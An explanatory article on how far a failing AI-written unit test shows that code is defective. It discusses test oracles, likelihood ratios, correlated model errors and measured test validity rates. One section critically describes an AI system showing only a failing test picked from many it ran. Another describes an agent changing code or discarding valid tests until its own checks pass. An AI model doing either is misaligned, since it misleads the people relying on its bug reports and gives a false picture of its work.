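# Reliability of AI-written unit tests as evidence that code is defective

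## Tests, oracles and the ways a test can fail

A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. Programmers have long written these tests by hand, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write them too. An AI system that reports a defect (a departure of the code from its intended behaviour) can therefore support the report with a unit test that the code fails. Anyone can run the test and confirm the failure, but sometimes the mistake is in the test. If the AI system worked out the expected result wrongly, correct code will fail.

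A test needs an input, some code to run on it (the code under test) and an expected output, which is the result that correct code must give according to the test. The documentation of *unittest*, a standard tool for running Python tests, has a minimal example that converts the text "foo" to capitals and compares the result with "FOO". The tool makes the comparison, but the test's writer supplies the expected output, "FOO".

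The example from here on is a function called `lower_median`. Its specification is to sort the list and return the middle element, or the lower of the two middle elements if the length is even. The following version has a defect.

```python
def lower_median(values):
    return values[(len(values) - 1) // 2]
```

Python counts positions from 0, so this picks the second element of both a three-element list and a four-element list. The arithmetic is correct, but the function doesn't sort the list first. On `[3, 1, 2]` it returns 1, although the middle element of the sorted list `[1, 2, 3]` is 2. If the list is already sorted, the answer is right.

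A test that exposes the defect takes one line:

```python
self.assertEqual(lower_median([3, 1, 2]), 2)
```

### Where the 2 comes from

Running the function is easy, but the expected result, the 2 at the end of that line, is harder to get because it has to come from somewhere other than the function. Here it came from the specification and some sorting by hand.

A test oracle is whatever is used to judge whether an observed result is correct. In most unit tests, it is the expected output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to work that William Howden published in 1978. In 1981, Howden described the oracle as an "external mechanism" for checking output, in a passage quoted at the start of DevelopSense's essay *Give Us Back Our Testing* (2015). The mechanism could be a table, a hand calculation, a simulated result or an informal description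 of the requirements. It matters that the mechanism is external, because if the only source for the right answer is the code under test, the code's output will always match it.

In the early 1980s, Elaine Weyuker addressed the problem of testing programs written to find answers that nobody knows. Davis and Weyuker introduced the pseudo-oracle, a second program that other people write independently for the same job, so that a tester can compare the two outputs. `lower_median` has one in Python's *statistics* module. The function `median_low` returns the middle value, or the smaller of the two middle values, and it gives 2 for `[3, 1, 2]`. Most functions in a company's private code have no independently written equivalent.

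The test oracle problem is the general difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on it and related topics from 1978 to 2012. They put 317 under specified oracles, which check the program against a formal specification, and 245 under derived oracles, which use other material such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Another 76 concern implicit oracles, which catch obvious faults such as crashes and need no predicted output. The last 56 deal with cases where there is no automatic oracle and the aim is to reduce the human tester's work. Barr and colleagues complain that researchers had spent nearly four decades successfully automating the generation of test inputs, while work on checking the results lagged behind.

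Older test generators mostly avoided the problem. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) describes their usual method, the regression oracle, which treats the current version's behaviour as correct and requires later versions to preserve it. Such a generator would run the defective `lower_median` on `[3, 1, 2]`, get 1, and write a test with expected output 1. That test necessarily passes on the current code. It can catch a future change in behaviour but not a bug already in the code, a situation that Harman and colleagues call the Regression Only Trap.

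A language model can use a function's specification, a comment or just the function's name to predict what the result should be. A test based on that prediction can fail on the current code, so it can reveal existing bugs. But the failure may not indicate a bug, because a prediction made without running the code can be wrong.

### Five tests for one function

Suppose an AI system writes five tests for the defective `lower_median`, and suppose that somebody has also repaired the function:

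```python
def lower_median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[(len(ordered) - 1) // 2]
```

A reference version is a corrected or accepted version, like this one, that researchers use as the standard of correct behaviour. Each test can now run twice.

| Test | Input | Expected output | On the defective code | On the corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[3, 1, 2]` | 2 | fails (result is 1) | passes |
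| 2 | `[1, 2, 3, 4]` | 2.5 | fails (result is 2) | fails (result is 2) |
| 3 | `[]` | 0 | fails (crash: no such position) | fails (same crash) |
| 4 | `[3, 1, 2]`, import line missing | 2 | fails (function never runs) | fails (function never runs) |
| 5 | `[3, 1, 2]` | 1 | passes | fails (result is 2) |

Test 1 does its job. The expected output follows from the specification, and the failure comes from the missing sort.

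Test 2 fails because its expected output is wrong. The specification asks for the lower of the two middle values, but the test expects their average, 2.5, which is the ordinary median and what Python's own `median` function returns. An AI system that goes by the word "median" and misses "lower" will write 2.5, and the test will fail with the message "2 != 2.5". Test 1 fails with "1 != 2". A reader can't tell from the form of these messages that the code is wrong in test 1 and the test itself is wrong in test 2. How often AI systems make this kind of mistake has to be measured.

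Test 3 is less clear because the specification doesn't say what the code should do with an empty list, which has no middle element. Both versions crash, and whether this is a defect depends on the intended behavior. `median_low` deliberately raises an error on empty data, but another programmer might prefer 0 or a special value that means "nothing here". The failure points to a gap in the specification that someone may want to know about, but it doesn't establish that the code departs from anybody's intention.

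Test 4 is the same as test 1, except that its file doesn't import `lower_median`. Python therefore stops at the unknown name before running the function. The expected output is correct and the code is defective, but the failure is not evidence of the defect, because the test would fail the same way for any version of the function.

The labels that the testing tool prints can weed out only some of these cases. Python's tool reports a "failure" when a comparison goes wrong and an "error" when any other exception stops the test. It would report tests 1 and 2 as failures and tests 3 and 4 as errors. The real bug therefore gets a different label from the missing import, but the same label as the wrong expected output. Errors can't safely be ignored either, because a function that crashes on an ordinary list has a bug, and the tool would report that crash as an error.

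Test 5 is the one a regression-oracle generator would write. It expects the wrong number that the defective code returns, so it passes and nobody looks at it. Once somebody adds the sorting step, test 5 starts to fail, and the repair appears to be at fault.

DevelopSense reserves "checking" for the comparison a machine can carry out alone and "testing" for the wider investigation around it. In that usage, an AI system that writes a failing test has produced a check, and somebody still has to investigate why it failed.

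### The four outcomes

A test run on two versions of the code can pass or fail on each, so there are four possible outcomes. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) sorts AI-written tests into these four groups.

| | Passes on the reference version | Fails on the reference version |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on the defective code | Bug-revealing (test 1) | False alarm (tests 2, 3 and 4) |
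| Passes on the defective code | Reveals nothing about this bug | Bug-accepting (test 5) |

Zhao and colleagues call a bug-revealing test "effective" or a true positive, and a bug-accepting test "misguided" or a false negative. They call a test that fails on both versions a false positive, and one that passes on both a true negative. The cells in the left-hand column contain the valid tests, which are those that correct code passes. Of the five tests, only test 1 is valid.

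None of the five tests belongs in the cell for tests that pass on both the buggy and the fixed code, but it is easy to write one that does. A test with input `[1, 2, 3]` and expected output 2 passes on both because the list is already in order, so the missing sort has no effect. Across the models that Zhao and colleagues examined, about 94% of the tests that passed on buggy code also passed on the fixed code. They were responding to an earlier study by Huang and others, which had counted every pass on buggy code as a sign that the bug had misled the model. Most of those tests had merely missed the bug. A second run, on the fixed code, is needed to distinguish tests that accept a bug from tests that don't exercise it.

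Barr and colleagues have exact terms for the two ways an expected output can be wrong. They define the ground truth as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything correct. Test 5 accepts the incorrect result 1 for `[3, 1, 2]`, so its oracle is unsound. Test 2 rejects the correct result 2, so its oracle is incomplete. It is also unsound, because a function that wrongly averaged the middle values would pass. Barr and colleagues add that the ground truth is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases, so any reference version is a stand-in for it.

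Test 3 shows a weakness in using the reference version as a stand-in for the specification. Suppose the person who repaired `lower_median` had also added a line that returns 0 for an empty list. Test 3 would then fail on the defective code and pass on the reference version, so it would count as bug-revealing instead of a false alarm, even though neither the test nor the specification had changed. Zhao and colleagues worked with Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects, each with a buggy and a fixed version. They treated the fixed version as the gold standard, so any program whose visible output differed from it on the same input counted as buggy. An experiment needs some such rule to label anything, but this rule makes the developers' incidental choices part of the definition of correct.

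Some failures that are correctly classed as false alarms in the table could still lead a careful person to a real defect. Suppose a test uses the input `[4, 1, 3, 2]` and expects 2.5. The defective code returns 1 and the corrected code returns 2, so the test fails on both. But the input does trigger the bug, and someone who saw the failure message and worked out the answer by hand would find that both the returned 1 and the expected 2.5 were wrong. I would still not credit the test with finding the defect, because it would have failed without the bug too.

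### Without a reference version

This sorting requires the corrected code, which nobody has in daily use. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own method. A person who receives a bug report from an AI system sees one run on one version of the code and doesn't know whether that version is defective.

Of the five tests, the defective `lower_median` fails tests 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the corrected one fails tests 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both versions fail four tests, so the number of failures can't distinguish them. Only tests 1 and 5 give different results for the two versions, and they contradict each other, because the expected output for the same input is 2 in test 1 and 1 in test 5. Choosing between them requires knowing that the function is supposed to sort the list.

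Harman and colleagues base their definitions on that judgement. They define the oracle as the answer to whether a given test should have passed or failed on a given version of the code, and deliberately leave open how anyone arrives at that answer. Any test that fails on the current version is a "weak catching test", and it is a "strong" one only if it should have failed. They also note that engineers can disagree about what the code should do, and suggest that for practical purposes the author of the change under review could decide. That person's decision about the empty list would settle test 3. A reader can settle test 2 without such a decision by noticing the word "lower" in the written specification.

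## How much a failing test should raise the probability of a defect

A person who sees one failing test and has no reference version can't be certain whether the code is defective, but should consider a defect more likely than before. How much more likely depends on three numbers: the share of programs in that setting that are defective (the base rate, p), the share of defective programs that fail the AI system's test (s), and the share of correct programs that fail it (f).

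In this invented example, an AI system writes one test for each of 1,000 programs, with p = 0.1, s = 0.6 and f = 0.05. Of the 100 defective programs, 60 fail their tests, as do 45 of the 900 correct ones. A program that fails its test therefore has a 60 in 105, or 57%, chance of being defective. If f rose to 0.2 and nothing else changed, 180 correct programs would fail, and the chance would drop to 60 in 240, or 25%.

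The general formula is:

```
P(defective, given a failure) = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))
```

The tests catch just as many bugs in the second case as in the first. The result is worse because correct programs outnumber defective ones by nine to one, so even a modest f produces many false alarms. Improving s doesn't help much. With f = 0.2, even if the tests caught every defect, a failing test would raise the probability of a defect to only 36%.

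A value of f = 0.05 does not mean that a failing program is 95% likely to be defective. Forensic scientists call this easy mistake transposing the conditional. Walker, Cowen and colleagues (2022) repeat a standard illustration in *Honey authenticity*: a cow certainly has four legs, but an animal with four legs isn't certainly a cow.

### The likelihood ratio and the base rate

The likelihood ratio, s/f, measures the strength of the evidence. It is how many times more often a test fails on defective code than on correct code. *Likelihood ratios*, an article for doctors, defines it as the probability of a test result in a patient with the disorder divided by the probability of the same result in a person without it.

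The ratio s/f is easiest to use with odds, because a failing test multiplies the odds of a defect by that ratio. A base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If s = 0.6 and f = 0.05, the ratio is 12 and the odds become 12 to 9, a probability of 57%. If f is 0.2 instead, the ratio is 3 and the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%.

If the ratio is 1, a failure is no evidence of a defect, even if the tests catch every bug. This can happen in practice. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had language models write small functions from short descriptions and had a model write tests for them. They judged the results against trusted versions. In one set of tasks, about handling software version numbers, the test-writing model saw only the short description. All 14 defective programs failed its tests, and so did both correct ones.

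Forensic laboratories have a verbal scale for these ratios. On the European version that Walker and colleagues reproduce, a ratio of up to 10 counts as slight or limited support and a ratio between 10 and 100 as moderate support. They also warn that a high ratio alone doesn't show the claim is probably true. A forensic expert can report the ratio and leave the court to judge the claim, but someone deciding whether to act on a bug report also needs a base rate.

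The base rate, meaning the share of programs that are defective, varies widely. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiments, it was as low as 3% for some models on HumanEval+, a public set of well-specified programming problems. It was 62% on their eight main tasks, whose descriptions left out some of the rules for unusual input, and 100% on four more tasks of that kind. The table combines some of these base rates with the two invented likelihood ratios.

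| Base rate | Chance of a defect after a failure, ratio 3 | Chance of a defect after a failure, ratio 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (measured) | 8% | 27% |
| 10% (invented) | 25% | 57% |
| 62% (measured) | 83% | 95% |

The same failing test is much more likely to indicate a real defect in code that a model has just written from a vague request than in a library function that many people have used for years. When every program tested is defective, a failure can't raise the probability of a defect, though it may still help locate it.

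The likelihood ratio doesn't necessarily carry over between settings either. The medical article describes it as unaffected by the prevalence of the disease. I doubt this holds for code, because better programmers leave subtler bugs. When Haeri and Ghelichi kept the test-writing model fixed and gave it only the short descriptions, its tests caught 11 of the 15 defective programs written by their smallest code-writing model but only 2 of the 11 written by their largest. Moving to a stronger programmer lowered both p and s. Measured values of f also ranged from 0% to 89% across the six test-writing models they compared under that condition.

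### Two claims in one bug report

An AI system that presents a failing test usually claims both that the code is defective and that the test shows the defect. The first claim can be true when the second is false. For example, a function may have a bug that the test never exercises, while the test fails because its expected output is wrong.

To separate the claims, split s into two parts. Suppose that, of the 60 failures on defective programs, 45 happen because of the defect and 15 happen for a wrong reason. With f = 0.2, the 240 failures are then:

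| What lies behind the failure | Number of failures |
|---|---|
| The code is defective and the test exposes the defect | 45 |
| The code is defective but the test fails for a wrong reason | 15 |
| The code is correct | 180 |

The first claim is true in 60 of 240 cases (25%), and the second in 45 (19%). In the 15 cases where only the first is true, a programmer who trusts the test will change the code to produce the wrong expected output and may leave the real bug unfixed.

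*Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) separates these cases in an experiment where the original version of each program is available. The researchers changed what each program does and collected the AI-written tests that failed on the changed version. If a test also failed on the original, they blamed the test. Otherwise, they checked that it ran the changed code before linking the failure to the change.

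Studies of industrial testing often report the share of all failures that come from the tests, which is different from f. *Efficient Black-Box Fault Localization for System-Level Test Code Using Large Language Models* (2025) cites two examples for tests of whole systems. Errors in the tests or their specifications caused 27% to 53% of the failures in a study of five automotive control units, and faulty or obsolete test scripts caused 27% to 46% in two sets of tests at Huawei. In the invented example, this share is 81% (195 of 240 failures), although f is only 20%. With the same tests, the share would fall to 44% if half of the programs were defective instead of a tenth.

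Past a certain point, a failure also makes a defect less likely. In *B4*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) model the case where both the program and the test may be wrong. In their model, a correct program passes every valid test and fails every invalid one, while a defective program may pass or fail either kind. So f is the share of tests that are invalid, which in the invented example is 20 in every 100. On defective code, 15 of these 20 fail and the other 5, the bug-accepting tests, pass.

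Suppose that a larger share of the tests is invalid, but valid and invalid tests each fail on defective code as often as before. Invalid tests always fail on correct code but only three-quarters of the time on defective code. Once fewer than about 31% of the tests are valid, failures are more common on correct code than on defective code, and the likelihood ratio falls below 1. In *BACE*, Silva and Perera (2026) derive a general condition of this kind for a system that treats AI-written tests as "noisy sensors". Test 5 for `lower_median` is the extreme case, because only the corrected version fails it.

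### Several failing tests

Suppose the odds of a defect are 1 to 9 and three tests fail, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the tests are independent, the ratios multiply to 27, which raises the odds to 27 to 9, or a 75% chance of a defect. Independent here means that if we already knew whether the code was defective, one test's failure would not change the probability that another fails.

Tests written by the same AI system can easily break this condition. Suppose an AI system writes three tests for `lower_median`, and the only mistake it might make is averaging the two middle values instead of taking the lower one.

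| Input | Expected output if it reads the specification correctly | Expected output if it averages | Defective code returns | Corrected code returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[4, 1, 3, 2]` | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
| `[8, 2, 6, 4]` | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| `[30, 10, 40, 20]` | 20 | 25 | 10 | 20 |

The defective code fails all three tests whichever way the AI system reads the specification. The corrected code fails all three if the AI system averages, and otherwise passes all three. Once the first test has failed, the other two are certain to fail on either version, so their failures add no evidence of a defect. If the first failure raised the chance of a defect from 10% to 25%, it is still 25% after all three fail.

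Failing tests from separate runs of a model aren't necessarily independent evidence of a defect. Haeri and Ghelichi had a model write tests three times for `excel_column`, a function that converts a column number into spreadsheet letters. All three runs tested the input 0 and expected an error. The specification covered only positive integers, and the trusted version returned an empty string for 0.

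They found that the tests also repeatedly missed the same bugs. On 29 defective programs, one set of tests written without the detailed rules caught 9. Adding a second set brought the total to 15, and six more sets found nothing new. If each set had had an independent 31% chance of catching each bug, the eight sets would have caught about 95% of them, instead of the 52% they actually caught.

Asking a different model may help less than one would hope. Some of the best measurements come from language models that judge answers instead of writing tests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges, which made them worth about as much as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*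 (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 for a panel of nine. A standard formula for the effective number of k judges with average correlation r, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), gives about 2.2 for that panel. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. These figures don't apply directly to unit tests, where a wrong expected output can take many forms. But I would be reluctant to multiply likelihood ratios just because two models each wrote a failing test.

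Sometimes the specification causes the shared mistake. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) sorts failures of generated tests by what is at fault, and one category covers specifications that contradict the reference version's behavior. If the specification is misleading, careful test writers will all make the same mistake, and getting tests from more writers won't reveal it.

More exact arithmetic on the same results is unlikely to solve this. Chen and colleagues use their model to choose among many AI-written programs by running each against many AI-written tests. They acknowledge that an AI that misunderstands a problem can write wrong tests that wrong programs pass. Cai (*When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, 2026) replaced Chen and colleagues' scoring rule with an exact calculation of each program's probability of being correct. With the default settings, the choice of program didn't change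 in any of 2,421 comparisons. The exact calculation still used the same assumptions and the same test results.

An expected output from another source is more useful. Silva and Perera's system treats the one to three worked examples in the original problem statement as almost certainly valid, while each AI-written test starts with only a 20% probability of being valid. If an expected output really is certain, f is 0 and a single failure proves the code is defective.

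### Tests that the reader never sees

So far the reader has seen every test that the AI system wrote. Suppose instead that it writes 20 tests, runs them all and shows only one that fails. If f = 0.05 for each test and the tests are independent, correct code passes all 20 with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. The AI system therefore has about a 64% chance of finding a false alarm to show. *Is Parallel Programming Hard, And, If So, What Can You Do* (2017) uses the same calculation for intermittent bugs to show that if a test fails in 10% of runs, 44 runs give a 99% chance of at least one failure.

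Reporting only a failing test from a larger set removes most of its value as evidence. With s = 0.6 for each test, an AI system that writes 20 independent tests for a defective program is almost certain to find at least one failure. The probability of at least one failure on correct code is 0.64, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 divided by 0.64, or 1.6. At a base rate of 10%, the chance of a defect after such a report is 15%. If the system had written only one test and it had failed, the chance would have been 57%, although the reader would have seen the same report of one failing test.

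Medical statisticians call this the "believe the positive" rule, which gives a positive diagnosis if any of several tests is positive. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) note in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that it usually lowers the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. They also explain that if false positives tend to occur in the same healthy people, fewer healthy people get one. Similarly, 20 unit tests that always erred together would have only a 5% chance of a false alarm, but all 20 would fail when one occurred. For real sets of tests, the chance of a false alarm is presumably between 5% and 64%.

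The 19 tests that passed are evidence against a defect, but it is hard to say how strong. A function that goes wrong only on an empty list may fail just one test in 20. Assuming that every test has an independent 60% chance of catching any defect would lead to the wrong conclusion that this result practically rules a defect out.

The reader needs to know at least how many tests the AI system wrote and ran, including discarded drafts, because a system that rewrites one test until it fails has made several attempts. Walker and colleagues similarly argue that a food analyst who reports that honey looks adulterated should disclose the data behind that opinion so that others can challenge it.

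### What running the test proves

A failing test is more objective than an AI system's opinion in one respect, because a computer has run the code. An AI system that only reads `lower_median` may be mistaken about what it returns, and running the function removes that possibility. But, as with test 2 for that function, the run shows only that the output and the expected output differ, not which of them is right.

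When a test fails, an AI system that tests and repairs its own code must decide whether the code or the test is wrong. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes code and tests together and revises them after each run. After a failure, the system may change correct code to satisfy a wrong test, or discard a valid test to suit wrong code. In most of its unsuccessful cases, the finished code passed the system's own tests but failed the project's hidden ones. Despite repeated runs, the code and the system's tests had converged on the same wrong behaviour.

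Haeri and Ghelichi saw the same thing with a function that converts seconds to text. The rules required leaving out units that are zero, so an hour should give "1h". A tester who hadn't seen the rules expected "1h 0m 0s". The model that repaired the code worked towards that wrong answer, and none of the repaired versions was correct.

They also measured the tests' sensitivity by running them on 18 slightly altered, wrong copies of the correct function. The uninformed tester's tests failed on all 18, while the tests based on the rules failed on 14. The uninformed tests looked stronger by that measure, partly because their wrong expected output made them fail more often, even on the correct function.

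## How often the expected output is wrong, and why

The false-alarm rate f depends mainly on how often an AI system writes a wrong expected output. Researchers usually measure the opposite, the validity rate, which is the share of tests that pass on a reference version. Results range from below 30%, for a small model that had little room to work out its answers, to 96%, for a leading model of late 2026 working from a long and carefully repaired specification. The models and the specifications each account for part of that gap.

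In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 100 invalid tests that language models had written from descriptions of Python functions. Two graduate students each identified why each test was invalid, and they agreed on 79% of the tests. A third student settled the rest. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Cause | Share | What it would look like for `lower_median` |
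|---|---|---|
| Expecting behaviour that the specification doesn't request | 28% | Expects the function to sort the caller's own list as well |
| Wrong function or wrong way of calling it | 19% | Passes three separate numbers instead of one list |
| Misunderstanding what the function does | 15% | Expects the mean of the whole list |
| Misreading the rule for a special case | 12% | Expects 2.5 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` |
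| Ambiguous or incomplete specification | 12% | Expects 0 for an empty list |
| Input that the specification rules out | 7% | Passes the text "312" instead of a list |
| Wrong output format | 7% | Expects the text "2" instead of the number 2 |

In 74 of the 100 tests, the expected output was wrong. The other 26 called the code incorrectly or gave it an input it was not meant to handle.

The list has no entry for miscalculation. A finished test shows the wrong expected output but not the reasoning behind it, so a reader can seldom tell whether the model misunderstood a rule or understood it but applied it incorrectly.

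### Miscalculation

A model that predicts an output without running any code has to carry out the computation in text. For `lower_median` on a list of twelve numbers, it must sort the numbers and pick the sixth, and one misplaced number can make the answer wrong.

Showing the model correct code isolates this problem fairly well, because the model doesn't have to interpret a description. In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Amazon Q and Llama 3.3 each write tests for the HumanEval problems, once from the benchmark's own code and once from the description alone. They ran all the tests on the benchmark's code and counted 151 errors. Of these, 98 (65%) were failed comparisons, in which the test's expected result didn't match the code's behaviour. Most of the rest were faults in the test program itself, such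 as bad indentation.

The models made 57 of the 98 wrong predictions with the correct code in front of them, and 41 with only the description. They may have written more checks when they could see the code, so this doesn't prove that seeing it made them worse. It does show that a model can read correct code and still get its output wrong. (The percentages that Alves and colleagues give for each model, such as 10.6% and 6.6% for GPT-4o, are shares of the 151 errors. They are not failure rates per test.)

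The lowest accuracy comes from Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*. They gave programming-contest problems to two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B (with step-by-step reasoning switched off), and asked for up to three tests in a strict format. They scored an expected output only if all the available accepted programs gave the same answer for that input. On one set of 114 problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B matched that answer 28% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B matched it 50% of the time. On another set, the rates were 44% and 59%.

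Systems that can run code can avoid miscalculation by computing the expected output instead of predicting it. *TestSuiteBench*, which measures how well coding agents write tests from a specification, found that some agents wrote their own version of the program while preparing the tests, without being asked. An agent can use that program to compute expected outputs, but, as with *TDD-Agent*, the program and the test may share a mistake.

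### Misread and silent specifications

A model can also calculate correctly from the wrong rule, as in test 2 for `lower_median`, where the expected output, 2.5, is the ordinary median instead of the lower one. Checking the arithmetic doesn't reveal this kind of error.

Invented requirements were the largest group in Taherkhani and colleagues' sample. In their example, the description specifies only that a function returns a sorted list, but the test also expects the function to reorder the original list. The expectation is plausible because some Python operations do this.

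Much everyday code has no written specification. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, found that AI-generated oracles are often based on something other than a specification. It warns that an oracle based only on the model's own knowledge can be wrong without any sign of it. If `lower_median` had no description, for example, a model might reasonably guess from the name that it returns the median of the lower half of the list.

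*TestSuiteBench* markedly raised the share of valid tests by correcting the specifications they were written from. The paper found developers' own documentation for a sample of open-source programs far too incomplete to write tests from, so it produced new specifications and had agents write both tests and programs from them. Whenever it traced a failure to the specification, it corrected the text and tried again, stopping when the specification caused fewer than 5% of the generated tests' failures.

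In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) had models write expected results from business requirements, without seeing any code. They found no detectable linear relationship between a requirement's rated ambiguity and the accuracy of the expected results, though their confidence intervals were wide, so they could have missed a real effect. They suspect that accuracy depends more on how specific the required behaviour is and whether the model saw similar behaviour in training. Ambiguity may also do less harm when the intended behaviour follows the usual convention.

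### Details that correct programs may vary

Two correct programs can differ in anything that the specification leaves open, such as the order of search results, the spacing in a report or the wording of an error message. Suppose the specification of `lower_median` said that an empty list must cause an error. One programmer might write the message "empty list" and another "no data". A test that expects exactly "empty list" will reject the second program, although both are correct.

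Checking tests against a single reference version can miss this fault, because a test may happen to demand exactly what the reference does. *TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared agents built on recent models across 300 tasks, running each set of tests on ten finished programs: the reference, four other correct programs and five incorrect ones. The most successful agent, built on Claude Fable 5.1, wrote tests that failed on the original code and passed on the reference in 60% of tasks. Its tests also passed on the other four correct programs and failed on the five incorrect ones in only 28% of tasks.

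Tests written by the best agent from each of six model families accepted between 50% and 77% of the alternative correct programs. Claude Fable 5.1's tests accepted 73% of them and rejected 79% of the incorrect programs. If every program the tests didn't accept counts as a failure, f is 0.27 and s is 0.79, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. GLM 5.3's tests rejected more of the incorrect programs (86%) but also half of the correct alternatives, so a failure was weaker evidence of a defect, with a ratio of only 1.7.

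These figures are for whole sets of tests, and a set fails if any test in it fails, so a single test would have a lower f. Li and colleagues also labelled a program valid if it passed the checks that came with the task, so some valid programs may have had bugs that those checks missed. Rejecting those programs would be correct.

Half of the 286 unsuccessful attempts examined contained faulty checks. Another 35% had gaps in what they tested, and 15% had errors in the way the tests ran.

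Exact expected values are especially risky in tests of numerical and random programs. *QTestBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating quantum code, cites probabilistic outputs and numerical tolerances as reasons why choosing an oracle is hard in that field. A correct program may return a slightly different number on each run, so a test that requires one exact value will sometimes fail even though the code has no defect.

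### Inputs with no right answer

Test 3 for `lower_median` used an input that the specification doesn't mention. Other tests use inputs that the specification explicitly rules out, so no expected output for them can be correct.

Liang and colleagues sampled 300 inputs on which accepted programs had failed or disagreed with one another. Some came directly from the models and others from small mechanical changes to existing inputs. Two doctoral students judged whether each input was valid, without knowing how the programs had behaved. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimated that both students would call 94% of such inputs invalid and 4% valid. For these problems, disagreement between accepted programs was much more often a sign of an invalid input than of a hidden bug.

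Unlike contest problems, most company code doesn't come with precisely stated limits on its inputs. Whether an input is invalid can depend on what the rest of the system allows, which the AI may not be able to see.

### Measured validity rates

Taherkhani and colleagues measured validity on two sets of Python tasks. BigCodeBench-Hard requires calls to many outside libraries, while LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems) consists of 161 hand-written problems. The models wrote tests from the task descriptions in three ways. They produced the whole test at once, chose the input first and added the expected output in a separate step, or repeated that second step several times so that the researchers could keep the most common output. The table gives the share of valid tests before filtering with the method the paper proposes.

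| Model | Tasks | Whole test at once | Output in a separate step | Most common of several outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | BigCodeBench-Hard | 62% | 70% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | BigCodeBench-Hard | 61% | 68% | 72% |
| Gemma 3.3 12B | BigCodeBench-Hard | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | LBPP | 54% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-5 mini | LBPP | 70% | 74% | 77% |
| Gemma 3.3 12B | LBPP | 38% | 45% | 53% |

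The last two columns show roughly how much random slips matter. If a model makes a different slip each time, the correct answer should win the vote. Voting raised validity by 3 to 13 percentage points, removing between a tenth and a third of the invalid tests. Most of the faults therefore remained. Some were bad inputs, which don't change when the model repeats the second step. Others were presumably misreadings that the model made every time.

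Newer models given better specifications do much better. The table shows the *TestSuiteBench* results for six models, including several from the second half of 2026. The agents wrote tests for 165 complete open-source programs, so the tests are not unit tests, but each still compares a program's behaviour with the behaviour expected from a specification. The last column gives the share of deliberately introduced defects that the valid tests caught.

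| Model | Valid tests | Introduced defects caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% |

Because the specifications had been repaired, these rates understate how often tests are invalid in ordinary work. Even at the best rate, a large set of tests produces many false alarms. Claude Opus 5 wrote roughly 600 tests for a typical program, and if 3.9% of them are invalid, about 23 will fail even when the program is correct.

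Validity is a poor guide to whether a test can find defects, as the last column shows. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same validity, but Astra's tests caught a third more of the defects. A test can be valid because it checks very little. In the studies covered by *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, the most commonly reported correctness problem was an oracle too weak to catch a bug it should have caught.

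Some studies treat the current code as correct because they have no independent reference. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models write tests for 895 complicated Java functions using four prompting methods, which produced 14,320 test files. They had to exclude 3,991 files (28%). Many of these didn't compile, and others were empty placeholders produced by one of the prompting tools. In 623 of the excluded files (15.6% of those excluded and 4.4% of all files), the expected result didn't match what the function did.

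The models saw the code they were testing, so the 4.4% measures how often they mispredicted what that code does. The figure doesn't measure how often they were wrong about what it was meant to do, because Shi and colleagues would count a test that correctly exposed a bug among the 623.

The models' total failure rates were 13.4% for GPT-5.4, 15.3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 17.5% for Gemma 4 31B and 65.3% for Qwen3-Coder 30B. These rates cover every kind of failure, including placeholders and code that doesn't compile, so they don't measure how often the expected output was wrong.

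In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 to write tests for six Java projects. On average, 59% of the tests passed when the models wrote them for one method at a time, and 56% when they wrote them for a whole class. About a fifth of the tests didn't compile. Incorrect expectations seemed to be the main cause of the other failures, but some tests failed because the model had set up the stand-ins for outside components badly. The researchers found these two causes hard to tell apart.

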